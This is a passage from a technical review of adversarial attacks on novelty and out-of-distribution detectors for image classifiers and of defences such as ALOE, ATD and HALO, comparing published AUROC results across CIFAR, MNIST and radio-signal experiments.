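Stoica and colleagues attacked five ordinary detectors to compare them with their own defence, ROSS. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several sets of novel images, including other small photographs, house numbers and handwritten digits. Their PGD attacks took 40 steps along the gradient of the score. One attack lowered the scores of known images and the other raised the scores of novel images, so the attacker was informed in both cases.

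Three of the detectors were MSP, energy and ODIN. The other two were GEN, which computes a generalised form of entropy from the network's output, and fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. Each cell below gives the AUROC in per cent, first with the known images' scores lowered, then with the novel images' scores raised:

| Known classes | Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
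|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 68 / 58 | 49 / 25 | 28 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 72 / 55 | 51 / 23 | 21 / 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | 72 / 57 | 52 / 24 | 26 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 69 / 53 | 50 / 26 | 25 / 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 76 / 70 | 59 / 44 | 36 / 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 50 / 43 | 32 / 22 | 18 / 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 49 / 47 | 20 / 23 | 2 / 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 50 / 47 | 23 / 23 | 4 / 6 |
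| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 54 / 53 | 28 / 31 | 5 / 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | 55 / 51 | 33 / 30 | 11 / 11 |

At a budget of 8/255, all five detectors do worse than guessing in both directions. On CIFAR-100, a budget of 2/255 brings them close to guessing.

The AUROCs at 2/255 understate the harm to an operator with a fixed threshold. The raising attack changes only the novel images, so the FPR95 threshold is the same as it would be on clean data. At that threshold, the MSP detector accepted 92.6% of the altered novel images on CIFAR-10 and 90.3% on CIFAR-100. The energy detector accepted 93.8% and 91.8%.

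An earlier paper, *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), got a similar result with a different attack. It applied PGD to push novel images towards randomly chosen known classes, without using the detector's score. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, ODIN missed 97.4% of the altered ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16, presumably out of 255. The altered images often had confidence as high as genuine known images, so detectors that look for low confidence would miss them.

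The averages by Stoica and colleagues may understate the problem for open-set recognition, where the novel classes come from the same kind of data as the known ones. Their novel sets include MNIST, and *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) points out that a detector looks more robust when the test includes a dataset as different from CIFAR-10 as MNIST's digits.

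*RODEO* includes proper open-set tests, with MSP on a vision transformer and a PGD attack of 1,000 steps:

| Dataset | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.4% | 2.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.6% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 0.0% |

The near-total reversal Enevoldsen and colleagues found with MLS on one small network therefore also occurs with MSP on four other datasets and a different kind of network.

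### Is one direction always easier?

Raising the scores of novel images damaged the ranking more than lowering the scores of familiar ones in every CIFAR-10 test by Stoica and colleagues, for all five scores and all three budgets. The same was true on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 2/255. Faking familiarity was also easier than hiding it in the informed attacks on TinyImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, the more damaging direction of attack changes as the budget grows. At 8/255, lowering the known images' scores was more damaging for energy, GEN and ODIN, while the direction made no difference for fDBD. Only MSP was still clearly easier to attack by raising scores. So neither direction is always easier, even for a single network design.

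The lowering attack cut the energy score's AUROC to 2% on CIFAR-100 but only to 21% on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because an attacker who lowers the energy score has to suppress every class with a high logit, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The known images' scores may start closer to those of the novel images on CIFAR-100, so they don't have to fall as far. But that should also make the raising attack stronger, and at 8/255 it was slightly weaker than on CIFAR-10.

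ODIN raises each image's confidence slightly before scoring it, and Stoica and colleagues argue that this should give it some protection against attacks that raise scores. Their text swaps ODIN's two CIFAR-100 figures for a budget of 4/255. In their table, the raising attack leaves an AUROC of 31% and the lowering attack 28%, which fits their argument. But plain energy shows the same pattern without ODIN's extra step, and on CIFAR-10 the raising attack does more damage to ODIN than the lowering attack at every budget.

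MSP's better result against the lowering attack on CIFAR-100, 18% compared with 2% for energy, may be due more to the attack than to the score. To lower MSP, an attacker has to bring other classes level with the top one, and a step that goes too far makes one of them the new confident answer. When MSP is extremely close to 1, which is most likely for known images, a computer may also round its gradient to zero, so the attack can't start. Chen and colleagues instead lower softmax scores by pushing the whole output towards equal probabilities, which might work better here.

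### Do distance-based scores hold up better?

Of the five detectors, fDBD has the score most like a distance, and it was the most robust on CIFAR-10. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, the raising attack still cut its AUROC to 18% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared more scores of this kind. They altered both the known and the novel images, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. But they used standard attacks on the classifier, which try to change its label and ignore the familiarity score. These are some of their results with CIFAR-10 as the known data, averaged over six novel datasets:

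| Score | What it measures | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD | FPR95, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of the class probabilities | 91.6% | 48.0% | 95.1% |
| ODIN | Confidence after a small upward step | 91.1% | 55.2% | 92.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average | 96.8% | 73.6% | 75.0% |
| KNN+ | Distance to nearby training images | 96.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| MGP-Maha | Mahalanobis distance, special training | 95.4% | 87.8% | 55.4% |

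The distance-based scores look much stronger, partly because the attack was not aimed at them. An attack on the label directly changes the class probabilities, and so the entropy, but it can leave an image's features fairly close to some class average. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis distance itself on a vision transformer, also at 8/255 and in both groups of images, its AUROC fell to zero.

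KNN+ and MGP-Maha also use differently trained networks, so their results don't isolate the effect of the score. MGP-Maha's network learns to arrange the known classes in two kinds of curved space, and this arrangement may matter more than the distance measure. It also isn't clear what a label attack should do to a novel image, since the image has no correct class to move away from.

The table's results for PGD and another attack, FAB, are identical to two decimal places for both entropy and ODIN. Two different attacks would be unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the smaller differences between detectors deserve little weight.

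### How much is known about MLS?

Li and colleagues list the maximum logit score (MLS) among those they tested, but their summary table for CIFAR-10 has no row for it. Stoica and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The nearest substitute is the energy score, which never exceeds MLS by more than log K, where K is the number of known classes.

Take one known and one novel image, and suppose that after an attack the novel image has the higher energy score by more than log K. Then

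MLS(novel) ≥ energy(novel) − log K > energy(known) ≥ MLS(known)

so MLS must also rank the pair the wrong way round. The necessary gap is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs show how many pairs the attack reversed but not by how much, so they can't prove that MLS would have failed equally often.

MLS would very probably have failed about as often as the energy score under the raising attack. Raising the energy score mostly means raising the top logit. This usually makes the classifier more confident, and the two scores are almost equal when it is confident. An attack that targeted MLS directly should do at least as well.

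Two sets of results on ImageNet networks involve MLS, and both come from altered known images. Lorenz and colleagues measured how well MLS detects images that fool the classifier, and the adaptive attack in *TriScore* evaded MLS without targeting it. Neither raised the score of a photograph of a novel object. Of the researchers covered here, only Enevoldsen and colleagues followed the gradient of MLS itself, and they did so on a single network with 20 known classes. It is still not known how small a change would be enough to make a novel image pass an MLS detector on an ImageNet network or a large transformer.

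### OpenMax, an early claim of robustness

Before most of this research, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult argued in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that an open-set method could also resist adversarial images. They introduced OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that adds an "unknown" class.

OpenMax uses all the logits, not just the largest. For each known class, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fits a statistical curve to the distances of the images furthest from this average. For a new image, the curve gives the probability that the image is too far from the average to belong to the class. OpenMax reduces the scores of the leading classes accordingly and adds the amount removed to the score for "unknown".

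The argument for OpenMax's robustness was that the logits of related classes rise together. A picture of a great white shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, so an attacker who raises only the great white shark logit creates a pattern that no real shark picture produces. To get past OpenMax, the attacker would also have to keep the other 999 ImageNet logits in proportion. Bendale and Boult illustrated this with a picture of a hammerhead shark altered to be classified as a scuba diver, which OpenMax rejected.

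"Towards Open Set Deep Networks", which introduced OpenMax, concedes that the method would miss an attack between similar classes, such as two kinds of shark. Its experiments left out adversarial images because the result would depend mainly on which attacks were chosen. Its claim that OpenMax would generally reject such images therefore rests on reasoning and an example.

Two years later, Boult and two colleagues tested it. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, designed an attack that imitates the class averages OpenMax relies on. If f(x) is the list of logits for image x and t is the average for the target class, the attack reduces

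½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

by following its gradient, and stops as soon as OpenMax gives the target class as its answer. In effect, the attacker uses OpenMax's own definition of a normal image as the goal.

Suppose, in a made-up example with three classes, that the average goldfish has logits of 12 for goldfish, 7 for shark and 0 for dog. An attack that only favours goldfish might produce 20, 2 and −6, which is a distance of 11.2 from the average, and OpenMax may well reject it. An attack that imitates the average might produce 11, 6 and 1, which is a distance of only 1.7, even though the goldfish logit is much lower than in the first attack.

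Rozsa and colleagues started from twelve images and tried to turn each one into every other ImageNet class, using a network called GoogLeNet. Eight were photographs of known classes. The other four were artificial patterns or random noise, and OpenMax had correctly marked all four as unknown. For comparison, they also ran an ordinary version of the attack, with a target of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others:

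| Starting images | Success against OpenMax, ordinary target | Success against OpenMax, class average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight known photographs | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Two artificial patterns | 72.9% and 81.8% | 94.7% and 98.2% |
| Two noise images | 75.3% and 79.3% | 95.1% and 95.6% |

OpenMax offered some protection against the ordinary attack, which almost always succeeded against the plain softmax network, but essentially none against the imitation attack. Only the last two rows concern false familiarity, and their inputs are patterns and noise rather than photographs of novel objects.

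The attack counted as successful even when OpenMax was unsure. OpenMax classified one altered stingray image as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%, so requiring a minimum probability might have caught it. But the attack stopped at the first success, and an attacker could raise the probability by continuing towards the class average. Rozsa and colleagues suspected that averaging the logits of a few correctly classified images would work about as well as using the exact averages. If so, keeping OpenMax's stored averages secret would not help much.

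### Do large pretrained models resist?

Larger networks trained on more data detect novel images much better when there is no attack. Fort (2022) tested whether they are also harder to fool in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. The main network was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection and then trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The novel images came from CIFAR-10, whose images look similar but show different classes.

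Fort also tested CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and text and can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The familiarity score was the picture's best match among the names of the known classes minus its best match among the names of the novel ones. This requires the operator to name the novel classes in advance, which open-set recognition normally rules out. For the test, Fort altered 128 novel images and measured the AUROC at a budget of only 1/255:

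| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| ViT-L/16, relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole, so the score depends more on how well the image fits a particular class. It was clearly the most robust of the four, but it still lost 25 points under the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

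These results may understate the weakness, because Fort did not search for the best attack within the 1/255 limit. The attack took 30 small steps past that limit, and Fort estimated each image's score when its largest pixel change reached 1/255. An attack designed to stay within the limit could have kept adjusting the other pixels.

However, the large image size helped this attacker. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32 by 32 CIFAR pictures before altering them. This let the attacker change 442,368 values, while an attacker limited to the original picture could have changed only 3,072. Fort found that the detectors were more robust at lower resolution, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on how small changes add up.

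*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that nobody had thoroughly investigated how well the detection of novel images by models like CLIP withstands attack. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* attacks several detectors, including CATEX, which is built on CLIP. The attack lowered CATEX's AUROC on an MNIST test from 92.3% to 1.9%.

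*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes detection with CLIP as fairly robust to common corruptions, such as noise, applied to both known and novel images. For most types of corruption, AUROC stayed stable or declined gradually even when the corruption was severe. A detector can withstand these corruptions and still fail under attack, because random changes mostly cancel out.

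### Attackers with less access

Nearly all these attacks require the network's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and see the response needs another method, and there is little evidence on how well such methods work against undefended image detectors.

*ATOM* (2020) describes a very simple attack that makes 75 corrupted versions of a novel image and keeps the one with the highest familiarity score. It requires no gradients or knowledge of the network. If the attacker can't see the scores, they can submit the versions one by one until the system accepts one. But the corruptions aren't limited to small pixel changes, so people may notice them.

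Researchers use transferred attacks, prepared on a substitute network, mainly to check for masked gradients. CEDA, one of the detectors compared in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), looked much more robust when the test left out transferred attacks. On MNIST, direct attacks on the paper's own models often got stuck because their random starting points were in regions where the output was completely flat.

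*HALO* (2025) runs a similar check by testing two defended detectors on each other's altered images, and adds Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks within 8/255 could not reliably degrade ROSS. Since all these detectors had defences, the results don't show how well an ordinary MSP or MLS detector would withstand the same attacks.

### Radio signals, where attackers have a motive

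Radio monitoring gives clearer evidence about transferred attacks, and people in this field have real reasons to deceive a recogniser. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, describe systems that identify a transmitter by tiny imperfections in its hardware. If unauthorised devices may be present, the system has to reject them as well as tell the authorised ones apart. A false familiarity attack on such a system could let an intruder pass as a trusted device.

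Yang and colleagues attacked related systems that recognise how a signal encodes its data. They used simulated signals of eleven types, eight known and three novel, and altered only the novel ones. They attacked four detectors: OpenMax; CenterLoss, which trains the network to keep each class tightly grouped; CGDL, which also checks how well it can reconstruct the signal; and OpenGAN, which learns from artificial unknown signals.

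The table shows the percentage of novel signals that each detector flagged under the iterative attack. The heading of each column after the second names the detector the attacker used to prepare the signals. The paper's text describes the rows and columns the other way round, but only this reading fits the clean results and the paper's conclusions.

| Detector under test | No attack | Prepared on OpenMax | On CenterLoss | On CGDL | On OpenGAN |
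|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 26.3 |
| CenterLoss | 25.7 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 26.3 |
| CGDL | 33.3 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 13.7 | 73.7 |
| OpenGAN | 33.7 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Attackers with access to the detector reduced the share of novel signals it flagged to between 0% and 13.7%. Attacks prepared on a different detector were much less reliable. Of the twelve combinations of detectors, five made novel signals harder to catch and seven made them easier to catch. Signals prepared on CGDL transferred best, perhaps because that attack also makes a signal easier to reconstruct and so changes its features more thoroughly.

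Those same signals cut OpenGAN's detection rate to 1.0%, well below the 8.6% from the direct attack on OpenGAN, so the direct attack probably made poor use of its access. OpenGAN is likely to be weaker than its own column shows.

The detectors also missed between 66% and 77% of the novel signals without any attack. The choice of classes probably contributed, because the novel types included QPSK and 16-QAM, which are close relatives of the known types BPSK and 64-QAM. In this respect the test resembles the familiarity trap with closely related birds.

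The experiment also did not reproduce the conditions a real transmitter would face. Yang and colleagues added the perturbation to the signal as received, with full control over every value. Zhang and colleagues explain that a transmitted signal passes through an imperfect amplifier, undergoes reflections and fading along the way, and then passes through the receiver's hardware. All of these would alter the perturbation before it reached the detector, so an attacker would need one that still works after such changes.

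## Does adversarial training protect the scores?

Adversarial training makes familiarity scores harder to attack, but the protection is partial, and it can make a detector worse on unaltered images. The method attacks images while the network is learning and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer. In its ordinary form it minimises

E_known[ max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f(x) is the list of softmax probabilities for image x. The cross-entropy CE(f(x), y) is the usual training loss, equal to −log of the probability of the true class y. The maximum is taken over all perturbations δ within the budget, and E_known averages over the known training images. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of PGD.

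Every image in this formula belongs to a known class. The loss rises if altering a picture of a cat changes the network's answer, but it does not penalize high confidence on an altered picture of a teapot, which belongs to an unknown class.

### What training on known images leaves open

*Better the Devil you Know* measured this gap on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack tried to push each image into a randomly chosen known class, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale:

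| Starting images | Attacks that reached the chosen class | Average MSP when they did |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known) | 22.9% | 0.81 |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 0.78 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 0.80 |
| PASCAL VOC | 54.9% | 0.79 |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 0.86 |

The paper's main result is that attacks starting from outside images succeed up to four times as often as attacks starting from known ones. The fourfold ratio is for noise images. For photographs the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.4, and digits were harder to disguise than known images. The gap was much wider for a network trained on digits. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the attack succeeded on 1.5% of digits and at least 95% of photographs.

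A threshold might still reject some of the altered photographs as unknown, even if the network assigns them to the chosen class, because their MSP averaged about 0.79, compared with 0.93 for unaltered CIFAR-10 images. But the same photographs already had fairly high scores before the attack, averaging 0.74 or 0.75.

*HALO* illustrates the problem with a toy experiment in which each "image" is a point on a plane. Two squares in the middle hold the known classes, and two squares in opposite corners hold outliers, meaning training examples from outside the known classes. An attacker can move any point by a limited amount, and the squares are far enough apart for a perfect detector to exist. A small network learned from 1,000 sampled points in four different ways. All four taught it to be unsure about the outliers, and they differed only in which points the training attacked:

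| Points attacked in training | Resists false novelty | Resists false familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known | Yes | No |
| Outliers | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The toy example leaves out the hardest part of the real problem, because its test outliers come from the same two squares as its training outliers. It also makes the two kinds of robustness look more separate than they are. In *HALO*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained only on attacked known images still had an average AUROC of 60.5% under false familiarity attacks, compared with 1.0% for a network trained with outliers but without attacks.

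### The price on unaltered images

Chen and colleagues found that, for CIFAR-10, training against attacks of just 1/255 lowered MSP's AUROC on unaltered images from 91.6% to 87.2% and raised its FPR95 from 51.7% to 67.0%. AUROC hardly changed for CIFAR-100 or traffic signs.

Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget probably does more harm to novelty detection on unattacked images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained against attacks of 8/255, and MSP then reached only 73.5% on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on CIFAR-100 without any attack. They used different novel datasets from Chen and colleagues, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure the effect of the budget alone.

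The choice of training attack can matter even more. Li and colleagues trained one network design in several ways and scored images by their distance to nearby training images. Without adversarial training, AUROC on unaltered images was 96.0%. Training against PGD lowered it to 60.3%, while training against the Jitter attack left it at 95.8%. Jitter adds random noise to its objective and favours smaller perturbations once the label has changed, so the images it produces may stay closer to ordinary ones.

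*HALO* attributes the drop in open-set performance to lower accuracy. Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and Vaze and colleagues had linked accuracy to open-set performance. But that link is weaker between networks trained differently, as these were.

Part of the loss may come from how AUROC counts known images that the classifier gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector that uses gradients, on an ImageNet network. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when the test included all known images, but 16.6% better when it included only those the network classified correctly. The usual test penalises MSP for giving misclassified known images low scores. An adversarially trained network misclassifies more of them, so its MSP may look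 worse partly because it rejects images that the network would have mislabelled, which an operator might want it to do.

### Adding outliers, then attacking them

Outlier exposure is the usual way to teach a network about images outside the known classes. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

E_known[ CE(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_out[ CE(f(x), U) ]

E_out averages over a collection of outliers, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, a uniform output has a cross-entropy of 2.30, the lowest possible value. An output that puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.15, so the training discourages confident answers on outliers.

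The second term in the outlier exposure loss depends only on probabilities, so it controls MSP directly and the maximum logit score (MLS) only indirectly. If the logits always sum to nearly the same number, as they did in Dietterich and Guyer's PASCAL network, a uniform output also means a low MLS. The main comparisons of these defences use MSP, entropy, energy or a dedicated output, so they don't establish how well MLS would withstand attack.

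#### ACET

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data, also proposed one of the first defences, ACET. In the form that *HALO* gives, it attacks the outliers and leaves the known images alone:

E_known[ CE(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ CE(f(x + δ), U) ]

ACET trains the network to give low confidence to outliers even after PGD has perturbed them to raise that confidence. This is meant to protect against false familiarity but not false novelty, and it requires a set of outliers for training. Li and colleagues report that ACET's average FPR95 under several attacks was above 60% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and above 80% with CIFAR-100.

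#### ATOM

Another approach gives outliers their own class. *Better the Devil you Know* trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked known images and attacked outliers, with an extra "background" class for the outliers. With only 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers, this training cut the success rate from 44.9% to 7.4% for attacks that started from ImageNet pictures.

ATOM also adds a class, number K + 1, and flags an image when

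p_(K+1) ≥ γ

for some threshold γ. It searches a large pool for the outliers that are most useful for training, a step known as mining, and attacks some of them to move them closer to the boundary between known and novel. Like ACET, it leaves known images unattacked, so it covers only false familiarity.

The results for ATOM show how much that omission matters. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured its AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 98.3% without an attack, 44.7% under false familiarity attacks and 15.6% under false novelty attacks at 8/255. It was 6.7% when the attack altered both groups of images.

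#### ALOE

ALOE, the defence by Chen and colleagues, attacks both groups during training:

E_known[ max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ CE(f(x + δ), U) ]

They compared it with simpler versions, which makes it possible to see what each ingredient adds. These are their results for MSP on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 in the last column:

| Known images in training | Outliers in training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both groups altered |
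|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked | None | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Attacked | Unaltered | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Attacked | Attacked (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Attacking the known images during training improves performance under attack the most. Adding outliers restores the clean performance lost this way, and attacking the outliers too adds another 13 points. Chen and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of images from the web, after removing the CIFAR images.

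The FPR95 was 54.0% even though the AUROC was 91.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, ALOE's AUROC under attack was 61.2% and its FPR95 was 92.0%. The attacks in all these tests changed each pixel value by a single step.

### What survived at a larger budget

#### OSAD

The open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) by Rui Shao and colleagues avoids outliers altogether. It attacks known images during training and adds layers to the network that are meant to remove the effect of the perturbation from the features. Its loss has three parts:

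classification loss on attacked images + reconstruction loss + self-supervision loss

The reconstruction loss is low when a second network can rebuild the clean image from the attacked image's features. The self-supervision loss comes from an extra task based on transformed copies of the image. Both losses are meant to make the features describe the object instead of incidental detail. An OpenMax layer then decides whether the image is novel, although OpenMax alone offers almost no protection against an attack that imitates its class averages.

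OSAD's original evaluation attacked the classifier's label, and its detector looked robust. It did much worse when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector itself. They retrained OSAD, ALOE and several other methods against attacks of 8/255 and tested them at the same budget. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the known data, using MSP for every method except ATD:

| Training | No attack | False novelty | False familiarity | Both |
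|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT (no outliers) | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| OSAD (no outliers) | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| Attacked known images, unaltered outliers | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a refinement designed to lose less accuracy. It did slightly better than ALOE under false familiarity attacks and under attacks on both groups, even though it was trained without outliers.

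Attacking the outliers had added 13 points at 1/255, but it now added almost nothing under false familiarity attacks (53.8% compared with 52.7%). Most of ALOE's advantage over the version with unaltered outliers was under false novelty attacks, which is odd because the two versions treat known images the same way. One possible reason is that the outliers now came from Food-101, a collection of food photographs that resembles the test images less than 80 Million Tiny Images does.

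#### ATD

ATD, the method that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, separates detection from classification. A network that has already had HAT training turns each image into features h(x). A second network, the discriminator D, then estimates the probability that the features came from a known image. A third network, the generator, produces artificial features g and tries to make the discriminator accept them. The discriminator tries to raise the following total while the generator tries to lower it:

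E_known[ log min_δ D(h(x + δ)) ] + α · E_out[ log(1 − max_δ D(h(x + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen[ log(1 − D(g)) ]

E_gen averages over the generated features. The minimum and maximum make ATD train on both false novelty attacks on known images and false familiarity attacks on real outliers. ATD does not attack the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

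ATD trains on outliers it generates and on real ones from Food-101, with α set to 0.5. It also uses images of house numbers to choose the best discriminator. Its performance under attack depends heavily on robust features. When features from an ordinary network replaced them, the AUROC under attacks on both groups fell from 69.3% to 2.9%.

### HALO and the state of these defences in 2025

HALO starts from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates two goals. One term rewards the correct answer on the unaltered image, and another penalises any difference between the outputs before and after the attack. HALO applies this to known images and to outliers:

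known: CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

outliers: KL(f(x), U) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The total loss is the average of the first line over known images plus η times the average of the second over outliers. During training, the network becomes confident on known images, so the attack in the first line has to lower that confidence, which makes it a false novelty attack. On outliers the output is close to uniform, so the same attack has to raise the network's confidence and acts as a false familiarity attack.

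The last term on known images is the "helper" from HAT. The helper image x̃ is x + 2δ, twice as far from the original as the attacked image x + δ, and its label ỹ is the one an ordinary network assigns to x + δ. Adversarial training tends to make a network keep the same prediction even well beyond the attack budget, which lowers accuracy, and the helper term discourages this.

*HALO* tested seven methods with CIFAR-10 as the known data and a budget of 8/255. The table averages its AUROCs over six sets of novel images:

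| Method | No attack | False novelty | False familiarity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES (no outliers) | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| OSAD (no outliers) | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

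The paper reports that HALO's average gain over the best rival on each dataset is 3.15 points without an attack, 8.99 against false novelty, 6.79 against false familiarity and 5.44 against both. The comparison includes only rivals that resist both kinds of attack. Outlier exposure and ATOM remain better on unaltered images. Under attacks on both groups, HALO's average lead over any single rival is larger than 5.44 points. It scores 12.9 points higher than ATD, the next best on average.

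MNIST inflates ATD's average. ATD scored 95.5% on MNIST with both groups altered, well above HALO's 77.1%. On the other five datasets it averaged 39.6%, below the 48.6% for TRADES. *HALO* suggests that ATD's unstable training overfits MNIST because the dataset is simple.

CIFAR-100 is the most relevant novel dataset for open-set recognition because its images look like the known ones but show other classes. On it, HALO's AUROC was 83.4% without an attack, about 67% under an attack in either direction alone and 48.9% under attacks in both directions, slightly worse than guessing. HALO did better on TinyImageNet, perhaps because the training outliers resembled it. Plain outlier exposure, trained on the same outliers, reached 99.97% on TinyImageNet but only 90.6% on CIFAR-100.

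#### How much of the lead belongs to the method?

ATD scored 69.3% in its own paper but 48.9% in *HALO*. The two papers used different novel datasets, and *HALO* also points out that the original ATD took its features from a network trained with a large amount of extra data. *HALO*'s main comparison used a feature network trained without that data. When both methods had the extra data, the average AUROC under attacks on both groups was 59.1% for ATD and 60.8% for HALO, so most of HALO's 12.9-point lead disappeared. HALO still led by about five points against false novelty, and the two were nearly level against false familiarity.

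HALO allows separate values of β for known images and outliers, so an operator can try to protect one direction more than the other, but the effect is small. Over three runs, settings that favoured resistance to false novelty gave 78.0% against false novelty and 80.4% against false familiarity, while settings that favoured resistance to false familiarity gave 77.6% and 80.7%. Raising both values of β from 3 to 6 had a clearer effect. It improved the result under attacks on both groups but lowered clean performance, and with it the results under attacks in one direction.

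HALO works with various familiarity scores. Replacing MSP with the energy score raised the average AUROC from 89.9% to 91.1% without an attack and from 61.8% to 62.7% with both groups altered. But *HALO*'s attacks on such scores raise or lower the entropy of the probabilities. An attack that targeted the energy score directly might reduce the AUROC further.

Larger label sets are still a problem. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, none of the methods tested in *HALO* had an AUROC above 50% when the attack altered both known and unknown images.

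### Does outlier data defeat the purpose?

Open-set recognition assumes that nobody knows what the novel classes will look like. ACET, ATOM, ALOE, ATD and HALO all train on images from outside the known classes. One objection is that this replaces the original problem with an easier one, where the detector only has to recognise more of what it has already seen.

Li and colleagues argue that training on outliers is inefficient because it requires excessively large outlier collections. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that ALOE's strategy works only if the training outliers closely resemble the novel images the network sees later, and that they usually don't. These researchers still use outliers, because adversarial training should expose a network to the perturbations it will face, and half of those start from novel images.

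*RODEO* shows what can happen when the outliers don't fit. It ran proper open-set tests, with 60% of a dataset's classes as known and the other 40% as novel, over five random splits. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent without an attack, then with both groups altered by 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Dataset | Adversarial, no outliers | ATOM | ALOE | ATD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80 / 36 | 75 / 4 | 80 / 37 | 69 / 57 | 97 / 85 |
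| Fashion-MNIST | 73 / 30 | 64 / 4 | 73 / 29 | 60 / 42 | 88 / 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65 / 21 | 68 / 5 | 52 / 26 | 49 / 32 | 80 / 63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62 / 18 | 51 / 3 | 50 / 18 | 51 / 36 | 64 / 35 |

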